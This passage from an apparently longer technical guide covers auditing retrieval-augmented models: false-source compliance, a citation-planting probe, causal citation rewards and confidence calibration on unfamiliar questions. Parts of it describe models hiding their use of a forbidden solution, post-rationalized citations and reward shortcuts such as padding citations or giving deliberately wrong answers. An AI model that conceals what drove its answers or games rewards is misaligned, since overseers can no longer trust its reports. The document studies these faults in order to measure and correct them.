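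Some of the edits are easy to recognise. One passage places an actor's birth in "Amritsar, Illinois", because the program replaced only "Chicago". Another published example gives Sri Lanka as the correct answer to a question about the rufiyaa, but the excerpt from its edited passage still says the rufiyaa is the currency of the Maldives. The researchers' automatic check found no original answers left in 200 edited examples, but all 200 came from the other collection they had edited.

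A model trained on this data might learn to pick out the name that doesn't fit, which would improve its test results without making it better at reading ordinary sources. The dataset's own test portion can't rule this out, because the same program edited both it and the training data. Ju and colleagues suggest evaluating with FaithEval, which at least uses a different kind of edit. An auditor should ask which kinds of edit the developer trained on and test with others. For example, if the training data contained random names, the auditor could move dates by a few years.

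### When the source is wrong

FaithEval counts following a false passage as success, whereas *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) counts it as failure and calls it *context compliance*. Chen, Qian and colleagues gave a model 500 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, with the misconception as the only source. With an ordinary retrieval prompt, the model answered 15.0% of them correctly. They did not ask the same questions without a source, so it is unclear how many of the wrong answers the false passage caused.

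The figure rose to 62.0% with a longer prompt that told the model to state the passage's answer and its own, compare the two and judge the claim on which they differed. On another set of questions, this checking raised accuracy with false passages from 63.0% to 78.1% but lowered accuracy with sound passages from 84.9% to 67.2%. Ming and colleagues found a smaller drop in accuracy on ordinary passages, from 90% to 85%, when they told Claude 3.5 Sonnet to report conflicts between documents.

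Chen, Qian and colleagues also point out that when a model answers correctly despite a false passage, the answer doesn't show whether the model spotted the error or ignored the passage. To help tell which, an auditor can add questions whose true answers appear only in the sources, such as a company's current prices. A model that ignores its sources will usually get those wrong.

*Harmful Factuality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, treats a silent correction as the failure. In its example, a student writes that Confucius was an American philosopher of the Civil War period, and a model asked to summarise the essay corrects the mistake. A teacher who reads only the summary would not know that the student had made it. When GPT-4o summarised texts with altered names and other details, it restored the original in just over 5% of cases. The rate was 11.8% for details near the beginning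 of a text and 1.0% for those near the end, so an audit should also keep the position of its edits fixed. Telling the model to use only the given text roughly halved the rate for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

The right behaviour depends on the task, as *Task Matters* also concludes. A lawyer who wants a summary of a witness statement needs its errors preserved, while someone who asks a health question needs the truth even if the retrieved page is wrong. Pandere and colleagues regard the tuned models' rejection of bare false statements as good judgement, but an auditor working for the lawyer would count the same change as a loss, so the auditor has to decide before the test which outcome counts as success. For many question-answering products, the best answer probably reports what the source says and explains why it looks wrong, so the scoring needs a separate category for such answers.

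## Planting words to see whether the citation moves

A model that answers from memory, as in the earlier Berlin example, can still give a correct citation. But if it picks the source only by matching words, it might equally cite a passage about Berlin's nightlife.

Wallat and colleagues call a citation *post-rationalized* if the model had its answer first and then found a document to fit. Their full definition requires a faithful citation to be correct and to point to a retrieved document that had a causal effect on the statement. Nobody can observe that effect directly, but an auditor can test two of its consequences. The first is that the model should change its statement or turn to other evidence if the auditor changes the relevant fact in the cited document. The second, which the planting probe tests, is that the citation should stay where it was if the auditor adds irrelevant material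 elsewhere and the answer stays the same.

### The original experiment

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to ground its answers in documents. They used Natural Questions, a set of real user questions that can be answered from Wikipedia, and gave the model five passages for each. They took a short cited phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", appended it to a different document and asked the question again.

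The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases (116 of 936) when that document was random. The rate was 57% for documents the model had judged relevant but not cited, and 55% for documents it had cited for something else.

These rates cover only the 63% to 70% of runs in which the original phrase appeared again in the new answer. Abbas and colleagues also note that the higher figures come from a condition designed to provoke the behaviour, so they don't estimate how many ordinary citations are unfaithful. The experiment covered one model and one set of questions. It didn't include a version of Command R+ from before its training on grounded answers, so it can't show what that training did.

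### The probe in three steps

Khan and Bhuyan rebuilt the test for a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages and ends every sentence with exactly one citation.
2. The auditor copies four consecutive words from a sentence to the end of a passage that the sentence did not cite. To keep the choice mechanical, these are the four words with the most letters in total.
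3. The model answers again with the same prompt. The auditor finds the sentence in the new answer that best matches the old one and checks whether it now cites the altered passage.

In one case, the question was who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model named Heath Ledger and cited passage 1, from an article about him. Passage 4, a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. Khan and Bhuyan added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of passage 4. The model gave the same answer but now cited passage 4, although passage 1 was still there.

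### What the control explains away

A raw count of such moves can mislead, because the model might have cited the passage even without the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan therefore subtract the rate at which it cites the passage when those words are absent. They tried three placements, and the table gives the range of the untrained base model's rates over four sets of questions.

| Passage that receives the words | What counts as following the plant | With planted words (%) | Without them (%) |
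|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved, but not cited in the answer | The matching sentence cites it | 2.9–14.8 | 0 |
| From another question, swapped in for an uncited passage | The matching sentence cites it | 2.2–10.8 | 0–0.9 |
| Cited in the answer for another sentence | Any sentence cites it | 78.9–89.6 | 100 |

With the last column taken into account, the third row is much weaker evidence of post-rationalization than its high citation rates alone would be. On Natural Questions, for example, the new answers cited the altered passage in 58 of 69 cases, but the original answers had cited it in all 69, because the researchers chose only passages that the original answers cited. Subtracting the control gives an effect between −10 and −21 percentage points. A rate that starts at 100% can only fall, so the negative sign doesn't mean that planting improved the citations.

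When the researchers counted only citations on the matching sentence, this placement did show an effect of 11 to 20 points, though only one of the four question sets was large enough for a reliable estimate. Wallat and colleagues say they counted citations for the planted phrase itself, so their 55% figure may not have the same error.

The zero in the first row is also somewhat suspect. The researchers picked each passage because the sentence did not cite it, so any disturbance could only raise the rate. Removing the four words restores the original input, and because they ran the model without randomness, it repeats its original answer. The control therefore can't show how often a citation would move after an edit unrelated to the claim.

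Citations seem sensitive to edits in general. In the third placement, 10% to 21% of the passages lost their citation after gaining words from the answer. In an example from *ProvenAI* (2026), the model cited exactly the right documents for a question about the nationality of two film directors. Yet removing any one of seven uncited documents changed the answer or the citations, and one of the cited documents had little influence.

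A stricter control would append four unrelated words. The second placement, in a passage from another question, comes closest to that control, because a model is unlikely to cite such a passage just because its input has changed. There the planted words added 10.8 points on Natural Questions, compared with 14.0 in the main placement. On the other datasets, the effect was about half to three quarters as large as in the main placement. At least half of the main effect is therefore probably due to the planted words themselves.

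### Search agents trained to answer correctly

Khan and Bhuyan used the first placement to compare the base model with three search agents, which are models that issue their own search queries while they reason. Other teams had trained all three agents from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. The training for one agent, R-Search, also rewarded steps in its searches. The table shows how often each model followed the plant, with the difference from the base model in brackets.

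| Question set | Base model (%) | Search-R1 (%) | ReSearch (%) | R-Search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 12.8 (−1.2) | 14.1 (+0.1) | 14.7 (+0.7) |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 (+4.3) | 7.5 (−1.6) | 12.2 (+3.1) |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 (−0.9) | 13.6 (−1.2) | 18.6 (+3.8) |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 (+1.3) | 3.6 (+0.8) | 5.9 (+3.0) |

Eleven of the twelve differences are statistically indistinguishable from zero. The exception is R-Search on RAGTruth, where the rate doubled and the 95% interval for the increase runs from 1.2 to 4.8 points. The p-value was 0.002 after correction for the three agents, and the result would remain significant after correction for all twelve comparisons. But the increase was smaller and not statistically significant under two other ways of scoring. It was 1.8 points with a passage from another question and 2.3 points when a citation anywhere in the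 answer counted.

The study had an 80% chance of detecting a shift of about seven points. A shift that size would be half the base rate on Natural Questions and HAGRID and more than three quarters of it on QAMPARI. A fall that large is impossible on RAGTruth, where the base rate is below seven points. The interval for Search-R1 on Natural Questions extends down to −6.9 points, so training might have nearly halved its rate there without the study detecting it. The results support the claim that no agent clearly improved, but not the claim that training left the behaviour unchanged.

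The models also answered different questions. Search-R1 replied "I don't know" to 52% of QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the base model. R-Search declined least often, and on RAGTruth it gave 346 answers in the required format, compared with the base model's 291. Some of R-Search's extra errors may therefore come from questions where the base model gave no answer to test. Comparing the two models only on questions they both answered would help settle this.

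Khan and Bhuyan switched off the agents' own searching and gave every model the same five passages. This kept the evidence equal, but the agents were no longer doing the task they had trained for, and an agent that would normally search again may decline to answer instead. All four models are also versions of one 7-billion-parameter model. None was trained on the same data without reinforcement learning, so any difference could come from the data rather than from reinforcement learning.

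None of the rewards included a score for citations, so an agent could answer correctly, cite the wrong passage and still receive the full reward for its answer. The comparison therefore tests whether rewarding correct answers also produces faithful citations, and there is no sign that it does. The comparison can't show whether a reward for citations would improve faithfulness or only the citation score.

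### What a moved citation proves

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that a model that cites the altered passage may be obeying the instruction to answer from the passages, since the passage now contains words from the claim. They did not check by hand how often this explains the citation.

The format makes this more plausible, because each sentence must have exactly one citation, so a model that finds apparent support in two passages has to leave one out. In the Ledger case, the planted fragment came just after a mention of the Joker, and together they looked a little like the answer, though a careful reader would not accept the fragment as support for a claim about *The Dark Knight*. An audit that allowed several citations could show whether a model adds the altered passage to its citations or drops the better source.

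Even a clear move shows only how the model chose its citation, not where its answer came from. The model may have read Ledger's name in passage 1 both times and then picked a source by matching words. A citation that stays put doesn't prove that the model used the source either, because a model answering from memory might reliably cite the passage that fits best. So the share of citations that move isn't the share that were unfaithful to begin with, although Khan and Bhuyan describe their result, roughly one in seven, that way.

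Evidence from inside a model supports the idea that citations depend on matching words. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) used activation patching on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a method in which researchers copy internal values from one run of a model into another to see which parts change the output. The paper identified a group of components that determine whether the model adds a citation, and found that they rely heavily on shallow cues, such as whether the answer and the passage mention the same person or thing. The study covered only one model answering short factual questions, but four planted words could trigger this kind of mechanism.

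Abbas and colleagues note that planting detects a citation attached without support, while their own edits to facts detect an answer produced without the sources. An auditor who runs both tests on the same claims can learn more than either test shows alone:

| | Citation stays after planting | Citation moves after planting |
|---|---|---|
| Answer follows an edited fact | The model used the sources, and its citation may be faithful | The model used the sources but probably chose its citation by wording |
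| Answer keeps the original fact | The model answered from memory and cited a stable but misleading source | The model answered from memory and probably chose its citation by wording |

### Telling the reward what caused the answer

Developers train models for citation quality, but usually with a judge that reads only the text. In *DR Tulu* (2025), a judging model gives each cited claim 1 point if the cited excerpts fully support it, 0.5 if they partly do and 0 if they don't, and the final reward also depends on how precise and valid the citations are. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) gives judged support a weight of 0.6 and correct format a weight of 0.4. A post-rationalized citation can earn full marks under either reward if the passage happens to agree with the answer.

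The same problem arises when a model explains its reasoning. In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) gave a model maths problems with their solutions and told it not to use the solutions. The reward models favoured correct answers but penalised explanations that mentioned using the forbidden solution. When one reward model picked its highest-scoring answer out of 16 for each problem, accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, while the share of explanations that mentioned the solution fell from 2.7% to 1.7%.

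Their correction starts with a causal test, in which they remove the forbidden hint and ask again. If the answer changes, they note on the original response that the model used the hint. The reward model then scores the response with the note attached. In a stricter version, they add the note only if the answer changes and the original answer matched the hint.

They used these scores to choose pairs of answers for DPO training. The table shows the percentage of responses that depended on the hint without admitting it. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for a reward model with 8 billion parameters and the second for one with 27 billion.

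| Training | Maths problems | Pronouns |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 24.8 | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reward | 25.7 / 27.2 | 13.2 / 20.8 |
| Note added whenever the answer changed | 24.5 / 28.3 | 8.0 / 10.7 |
| Note added under the stricter rule | 22.8 / 23.6 | 7.4 / 12.3 |

The correction worked well on pronouns but had little effect on the maths problems. Even with the majority answer from 16 samples, every trained model still did worse than the base model on maths. The measure also isn't fully independent, because it uses the same removal test that produced the notes, although on new questions. The method requires knowing in advance which hint the model might hide, but with citations the candidate sources are already listed.

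Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, built a causal test into a reward for citations. The reward compares how probable the model finds its own statement under two conditions:

reward = ln P(statement, given only the cited sentences) − ln P(statement, given everything except the cited sentences)

If the statement has a probability of 0.6 with only the cited sentences and 0.1 without them, the reward is about 1.8. If the model already knows the fact, the probabilities might be 0.90 and 0.85, and the reward is only about 0.06. The test therefore gives the weakest signal when post-rationalization is most likely. Abbas and colleagues tried using their own versions of the test's two components to detect claims made from memory. The average AUROC was 0.59 for the effect of removing the cited text and 0.67 for the effect of keeping only that text, where 0.5 is guessing.

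This reward also has a shortcut, since citing more text tends to raise it. In an early version of the training, the average citation grew from 84 tokens to 153, and on HotpotQA the share of cited text that supported the statement fell from 77.9% to 62.9%. Chuang and colleagues fixed this by padding the rejected answers with random nearby citations, so that length no longer distinguished the better answer from the worse. With that change, an overall citation score across five datasets rose from 73.8 to 77.9. Although the training signal was causal, this score came from GPT-4o's judgments of whether the cited text supported each statement. The citations therefore became more correct by this measure, but whether they became more faithful remains unknown.

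### The missing test

No published study appears to have run the planting probe on a model before and after training for citation quality. The closest evidence is the results for Command R+, which show that such training doesn't guarantee stable citations. Suitable pairs of models do exist, though. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026), for instance, compares two 30-billion-parameter search agents, one trained with a reward that takes citations into account and one without.

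Khan and Bhuyan propose using the probe in training, with a penalty whenever a citation moves to the passage containing the planted words. That would target the behaviour directly, but the probe would then become a training score that a model could improve without citing more faithfully. A model that always cited the first passage would never be penalised, because the words always go into a passage it did not cite. A model could also learn to ignore the end of each passage, where the planted words always appear. An auditor would need to vary the position and wording of the planted words and check that the citations are still correct.

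The audit would also have to be larger than this one. By the formula used earlier for human audits, detecting a fall from 14% to 7% takes about 300 claims per model, and a fall to 11% takes about 1,900. Both numbers grow when several claims come from the same question.

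## Calibration on questions unlike the training data

A model can learn to state the right confidence on its training questions just by learning how often it answers them correctly. The same confidence will be wrong in a subject where its accuracy is higher or lower. A calibration audit therefore has to include *out-of-distribution* questions, which come from tasks or subjects unlike those in training. It also needs more than one measure, because it is easy to score well on the most common one, the expected calibration error (ECE).

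### Drawing the diagram and computing the measures

A *reliability diagram* plots the share of answers that are right against stated confidence. To draw one, the auditor groups the answers by stated confidence, usually into ten groups that are each ten percentage points wide. Each group becomes a point or a bar, with its average confidence on the horizontal axis and its share of right answers on the vertical axis. With perfect calibration, every point lies on the diagonal. Points below it indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence.

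Suppose a model gives 200 answers and uses only three levels of confidence.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 18 | 45% | 5 points |
| 70% | 60 | 36 | 60% | 10 points |
| 90% | 100 | 75 | 75% | 15 points |

The ECE is the weighted average of these differences:

ECE = (40 × 0.05 + 60 × 0.10 + 100 × 0.15) / 200 = 0.115

*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, was used earlier to score detectors. Here it measures *discrimination*, which is how often a right answer has a higher stated confidence than a wrong one, counting ties as half. The 129 right and 71 wrong answers in the table form 9,159 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 4,242 pairs, and 3,135 are ties, so the AUROC is (4,242 + 1,567.5) / 9,159, or about 0.63.

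A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence has an ECE of 0, but its AUROC is 0.5 because it gives right and wrong answers the same confidence. A second model that states 90% on half the questions and 30% on the other half, and is right exactly that often, also has an ECE of 0, but its AUROC is about 0.81. On a new subject where the first model is right 35% of the time and still states 60%, its ECE rises to 0.25.

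| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always states 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| States 90% or 30% | 60% | 0 | 0.81 | 0.15 |

Someone who acts only on the answers the second model gives with 90% confidence will be wrong one time in ten. With the first model, they can't tell which answers are more likely to be right, so they will be wrong four times in ten.

The Brier score rewards discrimination, but a model can get much of the reward without any. If a model is right 60% of the time and always states 95%, its Brier score is about 0.36. Changing every confidence to 60% lowers the score by 0.12. Learning to tell the two kinds of question apart, as the second model does, lowers it by another 0.09. In this example, more than half of the possible gain comes from stating 60% instead of 95% on every question.

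AUROC is not enough by itself either, because subtracting 30 points from every confidence would leave the ranking, and so the AUROC, unchanged. The audit should also measure accuracy, since Tan and colleagues showed that some calibration rewards encourage deliberately wrong answers.

### One training task and six unfamiliar ones

Damani and colleagues tested their combined reward, which gives a point for a right answer and subtracts the Brier score, on the base version of Qwen2.5-7B. They trained the model on 20,000 questions from their modified version of HotpotQA. Each question came with eight paragraphs. The researchers had removed none, one or both of the two relevant paragraphs, for a third of the questions each. The model had to reason, answer, analyze what might be wrong with its answer, and state a confidence between 0 and 1.

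They compared this model with the base model and with one they had trained for correctness alone. They also tried four ways to get better confidence estimates for the correctness-only model. Two used a second 7-billion-parameter model as a classifier, one fitted with a logarithmic loss and the other with the Brier score. A third fitted a linear probe to the model's internal values, and a fourth used the probability the model assigned to the words of its answer.

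The familiar test consisted of 1,000 held-out HotpotQA questions with both relevant paragraphs present. The unfamiliar figures are averages over six other datasets.

| Source of the confidence | HotpotQA: accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC | Unfamiliar: accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness-only training | 63.0 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
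| … with logarithmic classifier | 63.0 | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| … with Brier classifier | 63.0 | 0.09 | 0.65 | 53.9 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| … with linear probe | 63.0 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 53.9 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| … with answer probability | 63.0 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 53.9 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Combined reward | 62.1 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On the training task, the combined reward nearly eliminated the calibration error with little loss of accuracy. On the unfamiliar tasks, it roughly halved the base model's calibration error, while correctness-only training increased it. One measure isn't enough, because the answer probability ranked the HotpotQA answers best but had an ECE of 0.36.

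The comparison with correctness-only training is slightly uneven because the two models had different instructions. The correctness-only model did not analyse its doubts, and the researchers obtained its confidence by appending a sentence to its output. When they gave it the same instructions as the combined-reward model, its ECE fell from 0.37 to 0.34 on HotpotQA and from 0.46 to 0.39 on the unfamiliar sets. So the instructions may account for about 0.07 of the 0.25 difference on unfamiliar questions, and the reward for the rest.

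### What the average hides

The appendix gives the results for each unfamiliar dataset. The accuracy and AUROC in this table are for the model trained with the combined reward.

| Test set | Accuracy (%) | AUROC | ECE: base model | ECE: correctness only | ECE: combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12.1 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.34 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 60.8 | 0.73 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.06 |
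| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 91.3 | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 41.5 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 45.4 | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 86.3 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Training made calibration much worse on CommonsenseQA, the easiest set. A model that is right 91% of the time can't be overconfident by more than 9 points on average, so most of the 0.30 calibration error must come from underconfidence. On SimpleQA, the hardest set, low accuracy limits underconfidence instead, so most of the trained model's error must come from overconfidence.

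Damani and colleagues explain that the correctness-only model looks well calibrated on CommonsenseQA by coincidence. Its stated confidence is between 85% and 100% on nearly every question, and it is right about 90% of the time on that dataset.

On GPQA, training lowered the model's stated confidence, and ECE fell by more than two thirds. But its confidence still barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.55 ± 0.05, where 0.5 is chance. SimpleQA alone accounts for about two fifths of the average fall in ECE from the base model, and GSM8K accounts for most of the average rise in accuracy.

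An auditor can check how much of a model's ECE reflects judgement by comparing it with the ECE the model would have if it gave the same answers but stated one fixed confidence for all of them. The trained model was right on 44.4% of held-out questions of the kind used in training, with paragraphs missing. If it had stated 44.4% confidence on every question in the six unfamiliar sets, its average ECE would have been 0.24, only slightly worse than its actual 0.21 and equal to the logarithmic classifier's.

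The fall in ECE is therefore weak evidence that the model learned to judge its own answers. The Brier score and AUROC are stronger evidence. The trained model had an average Brier score of 0.21, where the constant confidence would have had 0.26, and an AUROC of 0.68 instead of 0.50. The results support a real gain that partly transfers.

Two other starting models gave similar results. On the unfamiliar sets, ECE fell from 0.48 to 0.20 for OLMo-2-7B and from 0.28 to 0.17 for Qwen3-8B, and AUROC rose by about a tenth in both. After training, Qwen3-8B's ECE was higher on HotpotQA (0.23) than on the unfamiliar sets, so calibration error isn't always lower on the training task.

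### The variant with the best calibration and the worst accuracy

In a separate experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 15,000 maths problems with numerical answers. They also tried a supervised warm-up, first training the model on 500 of its own solutions with analyses written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. The table gives averages over five unfamiliar, mostly non-mathematical datasets.

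| Training on maths | Accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 47.8 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Correctness only | 52.5 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Combined reward | 50.9 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Warm-up, then combined reward | 43.8 | 0.18 | 0.66 |
| Same model, one line added to the prompt | 49.8 | 0.21 | 0.62 |

An auditor who looked only at ECE and AUROC would have chosen the warm-up variant, even though it was seven points less accurate than the version without warm-up. When the researchers read its outputs, they found that the model often worked out the right answer and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. They added a prompt instruction not to put arbitrary numbers there on non-maths questions, which restored six of the seven points but made both calibration measures slightly worse.

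The repair helps to explain the loss, but the loss still counts against the variant in an audit, because a user would not know that the prompt needed this line. The auditor should report the results with the original and repaired prompts separately.

### Small samples inflate the error

Even if a model is perfectly calibrated, the share of right answers in a small group will differ from the stated confidence by chance. ECE uses absolute differences, so these chance differences add up instead of cancelling. For a group of n answers that are right with probability p, the expected difference is about

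0.8 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With answers spread evenly over ten groups, a perfectly calibrated model would have a measured ECE of about 0.05 on 448 questions, the size of GPQA, and about 0.03 on 1,000. The 0.03 on HotpotQA is therefore about what a perfectly calibrated model would score on a test of that size. This upward bias shrinks when the real gaps between confidence and accuracy are large, so it can't explain an ECE of 0.30.

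The bias also favours models that state similar confidence for most answers. On 448 questions, a perfectly calibrated model that always states 60% puts every answer in one group, and its measured ECE would be only about 0.02. An auditor can estimate the bias for each model by simulation, keeping the stated confidences and randomly marking each answer right or wrong, with the stated confidence as its probability of being right. The average ECE over many such runs is what chance alone would produce.

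Damani and colleagues give margins of error for accuracy, AUROC and the Brier score on each dataset, but not for ECE. Resampling by question, as in the human audits, would give a margin of error for ECE too.

### Confidence values that stay bunched

A model may improve its average confidence without using a wider range of confidence values. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled answers to maths questions from three models before any calibration training. Fewer than 5% of the answers had a confidence below 50%, and confidence clustered at a few high values even when the answers were wrong.

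They then trained Qwen3-8B with Damani and colleagues' reward and with two others. During training, ECE fell from about 0.25 to 0.08–0.14, but AUROC also fell, from 0.71–0.74 to 0.64–0.68. The models changed how often they gave the few confidence values they used most, but did not learn to give wrong answers lower confidence.

This happens because confidence values follow the rule described earlier for answers. A value's weight grows in proportion to its probability times its advantage over the average. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right but almost always states 95%, and states 60% only one time in a hundred. Stating 60% has an expected advantage of 0.12, but its weight grows at a rate of only 0.01 × 0.12, or about 0.001. If the model already stated 60% one time in five, the rate would be about 0.02, sixteen times as fast.

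Their remedy, CalibSFT, adds supervised training before reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times. Each answer's target confidence is the average of the question's success rate and the answer's own score, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If 30 of the 50 answers are right, the target is 80% for a right answer and 30% for a wrong one. The researchers then pick equal numbers of answers for every target value, so that the model trains on the whole confidence scale. It learns confidence from both right and wrong answers, but reasoning only from right ones.

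They evaluated the models on eight sets of maths questions and eight unfamiliar sets, which covered general knowledge, reading and other reasoning.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Maths: accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC | Unfamiliar: accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 59.3 | 0.34 | 0.72 | 45.4 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Correctness only | 64.2 | 0.32 | 0.73 | 43.9 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
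| CalibSFT only | 58.5 | 0.14 | 0.80 | 46.4 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| Combined reward | 65.3 | 0.14 | 0.82 | 44.0 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| CalibSFT, then combined reward | 67.2 | 0.09 | 0.86 | 45.7 | 0.18 | 0.71 |

CalibSFT alone nearly halved ECE on the unfamiliar sets but made discrimination worse. Both measures improved when reinforcement learning followed. The test results for the combined reward weaken the finding from the training runs, because AUROC on the test sets rose above the base model's. One possible reason for the difference is that training kept only questions that the model sometimes answered correctly and sometimes didn't. These are probably harder to rank than a test set with many easy questions and many that the model can't answer.

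Across five reward methods and 16 datasets, starting from CalibSFT lowered ECE in 61 of 80 cases. DROP, a reading test, is one of the exceptions and shows why the count can mislead. With a reward called DCPO, the model was right 83% of the time and its confidence clustered around that figure, so its ECE was 0.02, but its AUROC was only 0.59. Starting from CalibSFT raised AUROC to 0.76, but it also worsened ECE to 0.14 and the Brier score from 0.13 to 0.17. The model that started from CalibSFT is more useful for deciding which answers to check, while the one that didn't gives a better estimate of overall accuracy.

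### Rewarding agreement between answers

A model's stated confidence can also be inconsistent across attempts. If it answers "Paris" with 80% confidence on one attempt and "Lyon" with 70% on another, the two figures can't both be right, because they add up to more than 100%. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to each question and added up the average confidence in each distinct answer. The totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA. On unfamiliar questions they often exceeded 100%, though by less than those of the model trained only for correctness.

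In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama model with Damani and colleagues' reward and found a related problem. The model's confidence varied between responses that gave the same answer. Damani and colleagues reported little variation when their own model reassessed a fixed answer, so the extent of the problem may depend on the model and on how much of the response changes.

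Yu and colleagues' method, Calibration with Semantic Reward (CSR), doesn't ask for a confidence at all. The model answers each training question eight times, and a judging model decides which answers mean the same thing. The score is

right answer: 1 + λ × share of the other answers that agree with it

wrong answer: λ × share of the other answers that disagree with it

Suppose five answers are "Paris", which is right, two are "Lyon" and one is "Nice". With λ = 1, each "Paris" scores 1 + 4/7, or 1.57, each "Lyon" scores 6/7, or 0.86, and "Nice" scores 1. Training should make right answers more uniform and wrong ones more varied, so that agreement becomes a sign of correctness.

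At test time, the model answers each question 16 times and a program groups the answers by meaning. The confidence is e^(−H), where H is the entropy of the groups, which measures how evenly the answers are spread across them. If all 16 answers agree, the confidence is 1. If they split evenly between two meanings, it is 0.5, and if they split 12 to 4, it is about 0.57.

The researchers trained three models on HotpotQA and tested them on it and on three unfamiliar datasets. Their headline figure, a reduction in ECE of up to 57% from the base model, is an average that includes HotpotQA. The averages below exclude HotpotQA.

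| Model | ECE: base → CSR | AUROC: base → CSR |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.13 → 0.11 | 0.76 → 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.24 → 0.11 | 0.77 → 0.85 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.18 → 0.14 | 0.73 → 0.78 |

Discrimination improved for all three models, but calibration improved by a large amount only for Qwen. Llama's ECE fell by 37% when the average included the training dataset and by 15% when it did not.

In Yu and colleagues' study, training with the combined reward of Damani and colleagues gave a lower AUROC than the base model's for all three models. But Yu and colleagues judged the combined reward by the confidence stated in a single answer and the base model by agreement among 16 answers, so the two results aren't directly comparable. The study's gains over the base model are more secure because both sides of that comparison used the same method. Those gains also held in 23 of 24 comparisons with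 other ways of turning the 16 answers into a confidence, although these all rely on agreement too.

Late in training, the reward can favor wrong answers over right ones, because λ rises from 0.8 to 1.2. If all eight answers to a hard question differ and one is right, the right answer scores 1 and each wrong one scores 1.2 by the end of training. On average, accuracy still stayed within two points of correctness-only training. On HotpotQA, though, Llama reached 27% accuracy with CSR and 31% with correctness-only training. With the agreement term alone, its accuracy fell to about 3%.

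### Changes of format and longer answers

Wang, Luo and colleagues also trained models to express confidence in different formats. With the combined reward and no CalibSFT, a model that used the words "low", "medium" and "high" had an ECE of 0.24 on the unfamiliar sets, compared with 0.33 for one that used numbers with two decimals. But its AUROC was lower, at 0.64 compared with 0.69. Its ECE may have been better because "high" was scored as 75%, which capped the model's measured confidence at that level.

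Because the researchers trained a separate model for each format, the comparison doesn't show what happens when a model that has learned to give numbers has to use words. Auditors could test this with little effort by asking the same questions in several wordings and formats. If calibration holds only for the wording used in training, the model may have learned which numbers to write in that position. In the maths experiment, one added line changed accuracy by six points, which suggests that such tests are worthwhile.

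All these results concern short answers, each judged right or wrong as a whole. A single confidence score for a long answer is hard to interpret. If an answer makes ten independent claims, each with a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 35%. Tan and colleagues describe an extension in which the model states a confidence for each sentence and a judge decides whether the sentence is correct.

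The judge's errors then affect the calibration measure. If the judge is wrong about one sentence in ten in either direction, sentences that are right 95% of the time will appear right only 86% of the time. A perfectly calibrated model would look overconfident by nine points, and training on those verdicts would teach it to understate its confidence.

### How different the questions have to be

An audit should include sets that are much easier and much harder than the training data, as well as sets on other subjects. If the model is right about as often on a new subject as it was in training, it could pass the test by giving every answer the same confidence. In Damani and colleagues' results, the three sets with the largest calibration errors, SimpleQA, CommonsenseQA and GSM8K, are also the ones where accuracy was furthest from the 44% on the training material.

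Difficulty can affect calibration even within the training subject. When Wang, Luo and colleagues tested the combined reward, accuracy was 91% on MATH-500 and 52% on MinervaMath, but average confidence differed by only about ten points. ECE was 0.08 on MATH-500 and 0.23 on MinervaMath. Both count as familiar because the model had trained on maths, but ECE was higher on MinervaMath than on HotpotQA (0.20), which counts as unfamiliar.

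To separate the effect of subject from that of difficulty, an auditor can choose familiar and unfamiliar questions by the same rule, such as keeping only those the base model gets right in four to six of ten attempts. The rule has to be the same because selection affects measured calibration. Even a well-calibrated model will look overconfident on questions picked because models tend to fail on them.

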